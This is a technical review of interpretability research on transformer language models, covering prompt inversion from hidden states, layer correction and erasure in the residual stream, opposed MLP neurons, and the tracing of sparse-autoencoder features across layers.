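Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, two different prompts almost never give exactly the same hidden state at the last token. A function is called injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

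The proof takes two prompts *s* and *s′* and considers how far apart their final hidden states *r* are for a given set of weights θ:

```
f(θ) = | r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ) |²
```

Every operation in the model is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so *f* is too. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of volume zero, just as a curve in a plane has no area. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can choose weights that pass the embedding through unchanged. If they differ only earlier, we can choose weights that make one attention head copy the differing token to the last position.

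Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. The rest of the proof shows that a step of gradient descent can't map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training doesn't produce collisions either. The result holds for all pairs at once because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length.

The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. In a second test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose states were closest together. They again found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

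To recover a prompt, their algorithm SIPIT uses the fact that a hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it:

1. Take the hidden state at the first position, run the model on candidate tokens and compare, until one candidate reproduces the state.
2. Keep that token and do the same for the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the text.

SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidate tokens to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. It was only slightly slower on states from the last layer than on states from the first. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in four bits, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token.

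Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, repeated the recovery on GPT-2 with their own method, which first searches for a suitable embedding and then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts completely, and 97.5% with more search steps and candidates. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT made no errors on the same 100 prompts.

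### The limits of the proof

The proof assumes weights and hidden states with unlimited precision, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that the theory doesn't cover rounding or common training devices such as clipping. Rounding makes some collisions unavoidable. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and specifying one of about 128,000 tokens takes 17 bits. For prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible last-token states. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, though, so real texts need not collide.

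Von Strauss tested Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at normal precision or with hidden states rounded to eight bits. When he rounded them to four bits, he found some in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with four-bit *weights*, but that is a milder test, because the hidden states computed from those weights can still differ by small amounts.

He also measured how far apart the most similar prompts are. The raw distance grows with depth, as in Nikolaou and colleagues' results, but so does the length of the hidden states, and the distance relative to that length stays about the same from layer to layer. Depth alone therefore doesn't seem to bring these prompts closer together, although their separation per changed token shrinks in longer texts.

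SIPIT also needs the hidden states at every position. When it reaches "Wars", it has already recovered "Star" from the previous position and has to find only the current token, so its success doesn't show that the state at "Wars" contains a usable copy of "Star". The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state.

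*Rep2Text* (2025) describes a decoder trained to reconstruct a text from a single last-token state at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Word overlap with the original, measured by ROUGE-1, was about 0.60 for texts of eight tokens and 0.36 for texts of 64. The decoder preserved the topic of the longer texts better than their wording.

### How a probe can fail when recovery succeeds

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is right in the strict sense of their theorem, but SIPIT and a probe solve very different problems, as a small example shows.

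Suppose the previous token and the current token can each be +1 or −1, and a layer stores them as the previous token and the product of the two.

| Previous token | Current token | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

All four states are different, so no information about the tokens has been lost. But the two states for a current token of +1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. SIPIT can still identify the current token because it already has the previous one and only has to compare two states. A nonlinear probe could recover the current token by multiplying the two numbers in the state.

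Information can also remain linear but become too faint for a probe to read reliably. If the current token shifts the hidden state by 0.01 along some direction, while the rest of the text makes the state vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 1, a probe reading that direction would detect the token barely better than by guessing. SIPIT runs the model on the exact text up to that point, so the variation from context is the same in the two states it compares and cancels out. The remaining difference of 0.01 is easy to detect at normal numerical precision.

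Later layers are in much the same position as the probe, because they apply fixed weights to whatever text comes in and can't rerun the model on thousands of candidates. But they can also read the state nonlinearly and use attention to access other positions, so a failed linear probe underestimates what they can use. Exact recovery overestimates it, perhaps by a lot. Exact recovery is the right standard for privacy, because anyone who has the hidden states and the model's weights may be able to reconstruct the text. Kaplan and colleagues' test is more relevant to the model's own computation, because it requires the model itself to use the state. In that test, the model could still produce the pieces of most multi-token words.

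## Do layers erase what earlier layers wrote?

Csordás and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about reading a negative residual cosine similarity as erasure. Features in superposition overlap, and the cosine can miss new features that a layer writes while erasing old ones. Arithmetic shows that the cosine can be a poor measure of how much a layer erases.

Take a stream that contains 100 features at right angles to one another, all with a strength of 1. Its length is 10, the square root of 100. A layer could change it in several ways:

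| What the layer does | Length of contribution | Residual cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes one feature | 1 | −0.10 |
| Deletes one and writes a new one | 1.41 | −0.07 |
| Deletes one and doubles another | 1.41 | 0 |
| Deletes 25 and writes 25 new ones | 7.07 | −0.35 |
| Deletes 25 and doubles 25 others | 7.07 | 0 |
| Weakens all 100 by 1% | 0.1 | −1 |

The cosine can thus be zero even when a layer has completely erased a quarter of the features. In the last row, the cosine is −1, its lowest possible value, although every feature keeps 99% of its strength. Multiplying the cosine by the relative contribution corrects this second error, since deleting one feature and weakening all of them by 1% then both give −0.01. It doesn't correct the first error, because the product is still zero when the cosine is zero.

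Superposition can also make the residual cosine similarity negative when a layer only adds a new feature. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. If the new feature overlaps at random with the 100 active ones, the overlaps mostly cancel, and its cosine with the whole stream is also around 0.016. But if it has an overlap of −0.02 with every active feature, which is hardly larger than chance, the overlaps add up to −2 and the residual cosine similarity is −0.2. Training might well favour negative overlaps, because they don't trigger neurons that respond only above a threshold.

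Better evidence for erasure would be a later part of the network writing the negative of something specific that an earlier part wrote.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Patrawala and colleagues looked for such reversals between whole layers by comparing the layers' contributions. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average cosine between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2. Typical values ran from −0.3 to −0.15, and the lowest was −0.4. Contributions of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. The opposition between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

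This partial reversal of one layer by the next is called layer correction. A cosine similarity of −0.2 is large in magnitude for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but most of each contribution is still unrelated to the previous one. If two neighbouring contributions are equally long, the second cancels 20% of the first, and the component that does so makes up only 4% of the second's squared length. At −0.4, the figures are 40% and 16%.

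The average also combines two groups of cosines across tokens and layers, with a large peak near −0.2, a smaller one near +0.1 and a dip between them at about −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues therefore count a pair of neighbouring layers as a correction at a given token if the pair's cosine is below −0.1.

They compared this cut-off with two null models. The first treats the contributions as independent random vectors, which puts −0.1 more than six standard deviations from zero. But real contributions are concentrated in fewer dimensions. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B where correction is most active, 500 to 800 principal components account for 80% of the variance. The second null model allows for this by comparing a layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These comparisons had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts the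 cut-off about three standard deviations below the mean.

The second comparison also shows that nearly all of the opposition depends on the particular token. If each layer wrote a fixed vector and the next layer wrote its negative, mismatched tokens would show the opposition too, but they show only about 2% of it. The opposition could still come from something both layers read at that token, without the second layer responding to the first.

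The opposition between neighbouring layers develops during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it either. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven training checkpoints each of OLMo 7B, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B, using about 500 tokens of a programming tutorial. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers showed no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after roughly half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. These changes all occurred during pretraining, before any fine-tuning for conversation.

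### Tokens, positions and sublayers

The number of corrections varies from token to token. Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 100 requests for essays, memos and similar texts, producing 79,000 tokens in all, and counted the corrections at each token. A line break averaged 12.4 corrections out of a possible 31, and the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation generally had among the most corrections, while words such as "cognitive" and "biodiversity" had among the fewest.

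They suggest that tokens need more correction when their meaning depends more on context. The digits "202" mean something different in "1,808,202" than on their own, whereas "biodiversity" means much the same everywhere. But the high-correction list also includes common words like "you", "not", "make" and "look", while the low-correction list is mostly longer content words. Word frequency could explain part of the difference.

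A second test compared tokens at different positions in 2,000 long Wikipedia documents. Each additional 1,000 tokens of context came with about one more correction per token. This fits the context explanation, but the effect is modest given that the thousandth token can draw on 999 earlier tokens and the fifth on four. The special token that opens a text had no corrections in Llama and one in Gemma. It has no context to process, but massive activations also make its hidden state highly unusual, so it is weak evidence for either view.

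Attention outputs from different layers tend to point in similar directions. MLP outputs oppose the previous layer's MLP output and the preceding attention outputs, and attention outputs also oppose earlier MLP outputs. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the correcting, while attention may supply the context for it.

### Does the second layer respond to the first?

To test for a direct response, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of the previous layer's contribution *a* the next layer received:

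```
input to the next layer = h + α a,    α from −1 to 1
```

The stream *h* already contains *a* once, so α = 1 doubles it and α = −1 removes it. They then measured the cosine between *a* and what the next layer wrote. The cosine fell almost linearly as the layer received more of *a*, meaning that its output opposed *a* more strongly. When they removed *a* completely, the cosine became positive, most clearly in the early layers, so the next layer was adding back some of what was missing.

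A single rule could produce both effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount the next layer writes along *a* is 0.3 minus half the amount it receives:

| Amount of *a* received | Amount of *a* written |
|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | +0.3 |
| 1 (normal) | −0.2 |
| 2 (doubled) | −0.7 |

This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. The layer pushes the amount of *a* towards 0.6, the level at which it writes nothing. "Erasure" is a poor description of this, because the layer adjusts the amount of a feature rather than deleting it.

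The intervention shows that the next layer's output depends on *a*, but not that the layer responds to *a* in particular, since a layer that counteracts nearly any change would give the same result. Adding a vector of the same length in another direction, such as the contribution of a layer five steps earlier, would distinguish these two possibilities.

### Some directions reversed, others reinforced

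The next question is whether the second layer scales back the whole contribution or only parts of it. For small changes, the Jacobian answers this. It is the matrix *J* for which a small change Δ in the layer's input changes its contribution by approximately *J*Δ. Patrawala and colleagues used its symmetric part:

```
S = (J + Jᵀ) / 2

Δ · JΔ = Δ · SΔ
```

The second line shows that *S* alone determines whether the response opposes the change. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. After the layer responds, a change of size 1 along one of these directions has a component of 1 + λ along that direction. At λ = −1 the layer removes this component, at 0 it leaves it unchanged, and at 0.5 it increases it by half.

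They took 50 cases with correction and 50 without. In each, they selected the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous contribution extended furthest. In the cases with correction, the eigenvalues formed two groups, a larger one around −1 and a smaller one around 0.5. In the cases without correction, the eigenvalues had a single peak at zero. A layer that simply shrank the whole previous contribution would produce a single peak below zero, so the correction appears to be selective.

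However, the 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the previous contribution's squared length. In the plotted layer, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative, so the layer would tend to oppose changes in most directions, whether or not they came from the previous layer. This makes the missing control in the scaling experiment more important.

The symmetric part also hides sideways effects. Suppose a two-dimensional layer responds to a change of (1, 0) with (−1, 5), and to a change of (0, 1) with (−5, −1). Both eigenvalues of *S* are −1, which looks like complete cancellation. But adding the layer's response to the change (1, 0) gives (0, 5), which is five times as long and points in a new direction, so the layer has moved the information rather than deleted it.

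Such turning may be common. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed full Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians came in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. A matrix of that size filled with independent random numbers would have almost 99%, which makes the result less striking. The complex pairs still mean that the eigenvalues of the symmetric part alone don't fully describe what happens to a change.

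Fernando and Guitchounts's other results partly support the idea of correction. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, roughly where Patrawala and colleagues found correction most active, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues correspond to growth. But Fernando and Guitchounts also compared the 64 directions in which one layer's Jacobian has its strongest output with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive, and the overlap was at or near chance level. The test therefore shows no sign of a dedicated channel between neighbouring layers, although it measures their strongest responses to small changes, not the contributions they actually write.

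### From neighbours to the whole stream

Layer correction sounds like an explanation for the long negative phase in residual cosine similarity, and it does push in that direction. Suppose that 16 layers have each written a contribution of length 1. Every contribution has a cosine of −0.2 with the one before it, all other pairs are at right angles, and the embedding is short enough to ignore. The seventeenth layer follows the same pattern:

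```
squared length of the stream  =  16 + 2 · 15 · (−0.2)  =  10
dot product with the stream   =  −0.2
residual cosine similarity    =  −0.2 / √10            ≈  −0.06
```

The 15 other contributions in the stream dilute the opposition to one neighbour. The same calculation gives −0.12 after four layers and −0.05 after 32.

Layer correction alone would therefore produce a weakly negative cosine that moves toward zero with depth. This could reconcile two descriptions of the middle layers. Csordás and colleagues found mostly negative values in Llama 3.1, while Curth and colleagues described contributions as nearly orthogonal to the stream in a wider range of models. A cosine of −0.06 would fit either description. A much more negative value needs another source, such as opposition to the embedding or to several earlier layers at once.

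Small cosines with distant layers could also change the sign of the residual cosine. If the seventeenth contribution had a cosine of +0.013 with each of the 15 contributions before its neighbour, these would add up to about 0.2 and cancel its opposition to that neighbour. Patrawala and colleagues found that some distant layers do reinforce each other. The residual cosine could therefore turn positive while neighbouring layers oppose each other as strongly as before. Layer correction also does not explain the short positive phase near the start.

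One could measure how much of the negative phase layer correction explains in a given model by separating the previous layer's share of the dot product with the stream from the rest. Comparing the two shares in Llama and in GPT-2, which has no layer correction, would show whether the negative phase depends on it.

### Heads and neurons that remove what others wrote

The clearest case of deletion comes from a very small model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a transformer with four layers and 512 dimensions. They tracked the output *w* of each attention head and MLP through the stream *s* with a simple ratio:

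```
projection ratio = (s · w) / |w|²
```

The ratio is about 1 while a head's output is fully present and 0 once it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in that third layer counteracted this output, and together they removed a median of 91% of it.

Janiak and colleagues then subtracted the first head's output from the input that determines what those six heads copy. Most of the removal stopped, and the ratio stayed at 0.91. This is much stronger evidence of erasure than a negative cosine between layers, because it identifies what was written and which heads removed it, and shows that they had to read it to do so. Unlike in layer correction, a full layer passes between the writing and the removal.

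However, the heads removed nearly the same thing regardless of the text. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom". Direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the output matrix, suggests that the first head contributed to this prediction. But by the same measure, the head raised "bottom" relative to "top" just as much on 300 unrelated texts. Its apparent contribution was nearly constant, and the third layer largely cancelled it. The best-documented deletion may therefore remove little information about the text.

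Individual MLP neurons can also suppress the tokens that activate them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters and found neurons in the first half of the network that respond to only one to five tokens, usually forms of the same word. The largest model has 5,351 of them. One fires at "weather", and its output raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" as next tokens and lowers the score of "weather". More than 80% of these neurons lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them.

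Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the identity of the current token, rather than burying it under later additions. This would be one possible mechanism for token erasure. But they measured how neurons affect next-token scores, and in English a word rarely follows itself. A neuron that makes a second "weather" less likely may serve to prevent repetition, with the loss of the input token as a side effect.

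The tendency extends far beyond such specialised neurons. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) compared the direction in which a change in the hidden state activates each neuron (its reader) with the direction the neuron adds to the residual stream (its writer). In three training runs of a 405-million-parameter model, the writer pointed against the reader in 83% of neurons, up from half at the start of training. Among the 16 strongest reader-writer pairs in each layer, the share was 98.5%.

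When Oh and colleagues shuffled the writers among the readers and continued training, each writer moved towards the kind of output its new reader had been paired with before. So training actively maintains the pairing. They do not explain why the strongest pairs are opposed or how this helps later layers.

They also found that a neuron's contribution retained, four layers later, about three fifths of the effect on other neurons' readers that pure addition would predict. Twelve layers later, it retained about one fifth. Both figures are consistent with a steady loss of about 12% per layer, rather than a sharp correction in the next layer and none after that.

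Opposed neurons and layer correction don't always occur together. Oh and colleagues found opposed neurons in retrained copies of GPT-2, but Patrawala and colleagues found no layer correction in that design. The timing also differs. In the public training runs, the strongest pairs in most layers became opposed within a few hundred steps, while neighbouring layers in OLMo 7B still showed no consistent opposition at step 33,000.

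### Why the weights seem to tell the opposite story

In current models, the weights appear to contradict the negative phase. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models from families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. A neuron in these models reads two directions and multiplies the results:

```
output = Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out
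```

Here *x* is the normalised hidden state, and Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. In all twelve models, the median cosine between *w_in* and *w_out* was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. By this measure, the early-middle layers reinforce what they read, and the last layers reduce it. The models include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual cosine similarity follows the reverse order.

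The gate may explain some of the conflict. Suppose that a neuron's *w_in* and *w_out* point the same way, and that its gate input is −1 at nine tokens out of ten and +2 at the tenth. Swish turns these inputs into −0.27 and +1.76, so the neuron weakly reduces its direction at nine tokens and strongly reinforces it at one. The average Swish output is −0.07, so the neuron opposes its direction on average despite having the weights of a reinforcing neuron. Oh and colleagues point out that a neuron's weights and behaviour can differ in this way when its gate is mostly closed.

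The measures also cover different things. Residual cosine similarity compares a layer's whole output, including attention, with the whole stream, while the neuron-level measure compares one neuron's output with its own input direction. Many of the reinforcing neurons also don't write exactly what they read. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin", a related direction that is partly new.

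They note that in GPT-2 and OPT, opposing neurons occur mostly in early layers. GPT-2 has opposing neurons early on without layer correction, whereas Llama has layer correction even though its early-middle weights mostly favour reinforcement. Evidently, the signs of individual neurons' weights can't predict whether neighbouring layers will oppose each other.

### Why would a model undo its own work?

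Patrawala and colleagues' propose-and-reject hypothesis is that the layers work in pairs. One layer writes several candidate features, and the next, with more context from its attention sublayer, removes those that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", the first layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the second would remove the wrong ones.

This would explain why the correction is selective, why it comes mostly from the next layer and why it increases with context. But Patrawala and colleagues did not test the hypothesis by identifying candidate features or checking whether the removed directions stand for wrong guesses. Researchers could test it directly by giving a model the same digits in numbers of different lengths, using probes to find the directions for the possible meanings, and checking whether the next layer removes only those ruled out by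 context.

The older explanation for erasure is that it clears space for new features. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists two kinds of component that might do this: attention heads that attend to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read, and neurons with strongly opposed input and output weights. These neurons fire very often, which would fit general erasure better than the removal of one rare feature.

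Layer correction is an odd way to save space, though. If a layer writes something and the next layer removes it, only one layer has had the chance to use it. It would be more useful to keep each feature until several layers had read it. The delayed removal in the four-layer model fits the space-saving explanation better, although it is strange for a layer to write a nearly constant output at all.

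Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama 3.1 8B, small changes to the embedding affect the final hidden state along only about seven effective directions. In OLMo 3, the equivalent number fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards. These results don't establish large-scale erasure, because the measure weights each direction by the square of its strength. It can therefore drop when a few directions grow much stronger and the others stay the same.

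Another possible explanation is that layers remove a vector shared across tokens. For layer correction, the comparison between different tokens practically rules this out. It could still explain the negative phase in residual cosine similarity, because the published profiles use uncentred hidden states, and the deleted output in the four-layer model shows that such removal does happen. The same control would settle this question by comparing each contribution with the residual stream at a different token and measuring how much of the negative value remains.

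Layers might also oppose the stream to limit its length. In the example with 16 contributions, each new layer adds 0.6 to the squared length instead of 1, so after 32 layers the stream is about 22% shorter than it would otherwise be. If layers do this to limit length, it works poorly, since the *Primer* reports that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth in several models.

A related idea is that, because of normalisation, a layer might write too much and leave the excess for the next layer to remove. Each sublayer receives a rescaled copy of the stream, which carries no information about the stream's original length. Patrawala and colleagues checked models with different normalisation. Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. This should make lengths easier to predict, but layer correction is stronger in Gemma 2 than in the first Gemma. OLMo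 2, which normalises only the outputs, also has layer correction. The selective pattern of reversed and reinforced directions is further evidence against a simple excess.

Finally, correction could be the normal working of a mechanism that researchers notice mainly when they damage a model. When they remove an earlier part of a network, later parts compensate, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes one way erasure can produce this effect. Suppose an early component raises a token's score by 10 points and a later one responds by lowering it by 7, for a net gain of 3. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 10 and the model appears to have repaired itself. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair in MLP layers to small sets of neurons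 that behave like this.

In the scaling experiment, the next layer stopped opposing the missing contribution and began to supply it. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

Models are also unlikely to learn layer correction to protect against missing parts. The obvious way to encourage such protection is dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, but GPT-2 and Phi-3, which have dropout after their attention and MLP sublayers, are the models without layer correction. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout prevents it, but these models also differ from the others in other ways. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

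### Consequences for SAE labels and steering

If the next layer reverses part of what a layer writes, a sparse autoencoder trained at a single depth will find features that are about to disappear alongside features that last. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why automatic labels often fit badly. In earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model judged more than half of the active features to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that reversal may affect steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the stream to change the model's behaviour, sometimes at up to ten times the feature's highest natural value. The next layer might cancel smaller additions. However, this doesn't easily explain why such large additions would be needed. If the next layer removes 20%, an addition 1.25 times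 as large compensates. If it removes everything, a larger addition helps only once the correction reaches its limit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correction does begin to weaken when the previous contribution exceeds about three times its normal size. Neither suggestion has been tested directly. One test would be to steer along directions that the next layer reverses and along directions that it leaves alone, and compare the sizes of the additions needed.

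## Do individual features survive from one layer to the next?

If a layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote, some features in the residual stream should be short-lived. The cosine similarity between two layers' whole contributions can't show which ones, so researchers have used sparse autoencoders to try to follow individual features through the network.

Researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each layer, and each SAE's dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order. Feature 500 at layer 6 therefore has no special relation to feature 500 at layer 7. To test whether a feature survives, researchers must first decide which entry in the next layer's dictionary, if any, is the same feature.

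### Recognising a feature in the next layer

An SAE feature has an encoder and a decoder direction. The encoder computes how active the feature is in a given hidden state, and this activity is zero for most tokens. The SAE adds the decoder direction to its reconstruction in proportion to that activity.

The matching method that needs the least compute pairs each feature with the feature in the next layer's dictionary whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. This requires only the SAEs' weights, but several features can end up with the same match. One-to-one assignment prevents this by searching for the pairing of the two whole dictionaries with the smallest total difference, but it gives every feature a partner, even features with no real counterpart. Researchers can also run both SAEs on a large body of text and correlate the features' activity. Training one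 SAE on the hidden states of all layers avoids the need for matching, because the same dictionary entry can be active at several depths.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ completely, even when the SAEs reconstruct every hidden state perfectly. Two features can have the same decoder direction but never be active together, or have directions at right angles but always be active together.

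Feature splitting can cause a study to count a feature as lost when it is still represented. Suppose that one dictionary has a single feature for London, and the other has two features with that same direction, one active in travel writing and one in political news. Both have a decoder similarity of 1 with the single feature. If each accounts for half of the single feature's squared activity, its activation similarity with that feature is √0.5, or about 0.71. A study that requires an activation similarity of 0.95 would count the London feature as lost, although the two features together represent it completely.

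### Early counts in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) correlated feature activity in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer. They chose this threshold by judging whether the automatic descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. A feature for "panic" persisted, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at every step from layer 0 to layer 6. Other features seemed to combine earlier ones. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless the layer-1 features for the Baltic region and for place names were both active.

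A missing match could also mean that the feature is still in the stream but the next SAE fails to represent it, in which case the feature should appear in that SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues projected the error onto the directions of the unmatched features and found no sign of them, which they took to suggest that the features no longer exist in the next layer. But a small error along a direction only means that the next SAE reconstructs the hidden state well in that direction, which it may do by combining several other features. Projecting the hidden state itself would have been a better test.

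Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features one-to-one across layers, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They multiplied each decoder direction by the activation level at which its feature switches on. This threshold rises with depth, as does the length of the hidden states, so the scaling makes the comparison reflect the features' actual sizes. A language model then compared automatic descriptions of the matched features. It rated almost no pairs in the first layers as having the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the early-layer SAEs, which differ widely in how many features they use per token and so have dictionaries that are hard to match. They don't present the result as proof that early features are short-lived.

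### Tracing features back to their source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one requirement and asked where each feature in Gemma 2 2B came from. For a feature in the stream after a layer, they looked for the most similar decoder direction in the stream before the layer, in the layer's attention output and in its MLP output. This gives four cases:

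| Close match in the earlier stream | Close match in the attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried over |
| Yes | Yes | Processed |
| No | Yes | Newly created |
| No | No | Unexplained |

To see how often each case occurs, they recorded which of a feature's best matches were active whenever the feature itself was active. They used web text, short stories, mathematical writing and Python code. The results fall into three rough depth ranges:

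- In layers 0 to 5, the sources were uncertain, and many active features had no active match at all.
- In layers 6 to 15, the mix of sources was fairly stable.
- In layers 16 to 25, more and more features were carried over from the earlier stream. After layer 18, fewer came from the MLP alone.

The unexplained group was the largest overall, which Laptev and colleagues attribute to sporadic activity or matching errors. The same feature often fell into different groups in different contexts, so "carried over" describes a feature only at a particular token. Attention seemed to contribute little, but the researchers had trained the attention SAEs themselves and suspect these were poor. When they repeated the analysis with public SAEs for a Llama model, attention was a common source of features. The three layer ranges were similar in that model, at 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31.

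A high cosine between two features doesn't prove that one gives rise to the other, so Laptev and colleagues ran a deactivation test at layers 6, 12 and 18. They subtracted a feature's best match from the hidden state or sublayer output where the match occurred, and checked whether the feature still became active. Removing the best match worked far better than removing a random one of the five closest matches, so the cosine does indicate a causal link. When a feature had several active sources, switching it off usually required removing all of them. In many of these cases, removing one source left the feature active with no identifiable source about as often as it switched the feature off, which means that the matches miss some of the feature's causes.

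Laptev and colleagues built "flow graphs" that trace a feature through the whole model by linking best matches from layer to layer. One graph starts from a layer-24 feature for particle physics and leads back to features for experiments and abstract particle physics in the first six layers. Its links vary greatly in strength. At layer 7, the cosine with the previous stream is 0.30, compared with 0.82 for the best match in the MLP output. At layer 17, the figures are 0.48 and 0.79. In some of their steering experiments, the researchers cut a graph wherever the cosine with the previous stream fell below 0.5, and by that rule this graph would break at both layers. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the graph shows one feature that changes or several that replace one another.

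### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching by training a single SAE on the hidden states of every layer, mainly in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They treated a token's states at different layers as separate training examples. They had first tried joining these states into one long vector, but then a single set of features describes all the layers, so it doesn't show at which layer a feature is active. For each hidden state, the SAE kept only the 32 most active features. It reconstructed the states about as well as separate SAEs for each layer did.

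Lawson and colleagues found that in a single prompt, most features were active at only one layer, though that layer could differ from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, because neighbouring hidden states are so similar, especially in larger models.

To quantify this, they calculated how a feature's activity at one token is distributed over the layers:

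```
share at layer l = activity at layer l / total activity over all layers
```

The variance of the layer number under this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. They compared this variance with the one they got by pooling all the tokens at which the feature is active. Two invented features, each equally active at two tokens, show the difference:

| Feature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Variance within a token | Variance over both tokens |
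|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | Layers 3 to 9 | Layers 3 to 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Short-lived | Layer 3 only | Layer 9 only | 0 | 9 |

Real features were much more like the second kind. The pooled variance of a single feature was 54% to 88% of the variance over all features, and this share broadly increased with model size. The variance within a single token was about 1% to 10% of the pooled variance. Lawson and colleagues describe the gap as about two orders of magnitude, which matches the 1% end of that range. They found the same general pattern in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

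Hidden states can stay similar from one layer to the next even when most of their features don't survive. Suppose a state consists of 32 orthogonal features, one with strength 10 and 31 with strength 0.5. If the next layer keeps the strong feature and replaces the others with new features of the same strength, orthogonal to each other and to all the old ones, the two states still have a cosine similarity of 0.93.

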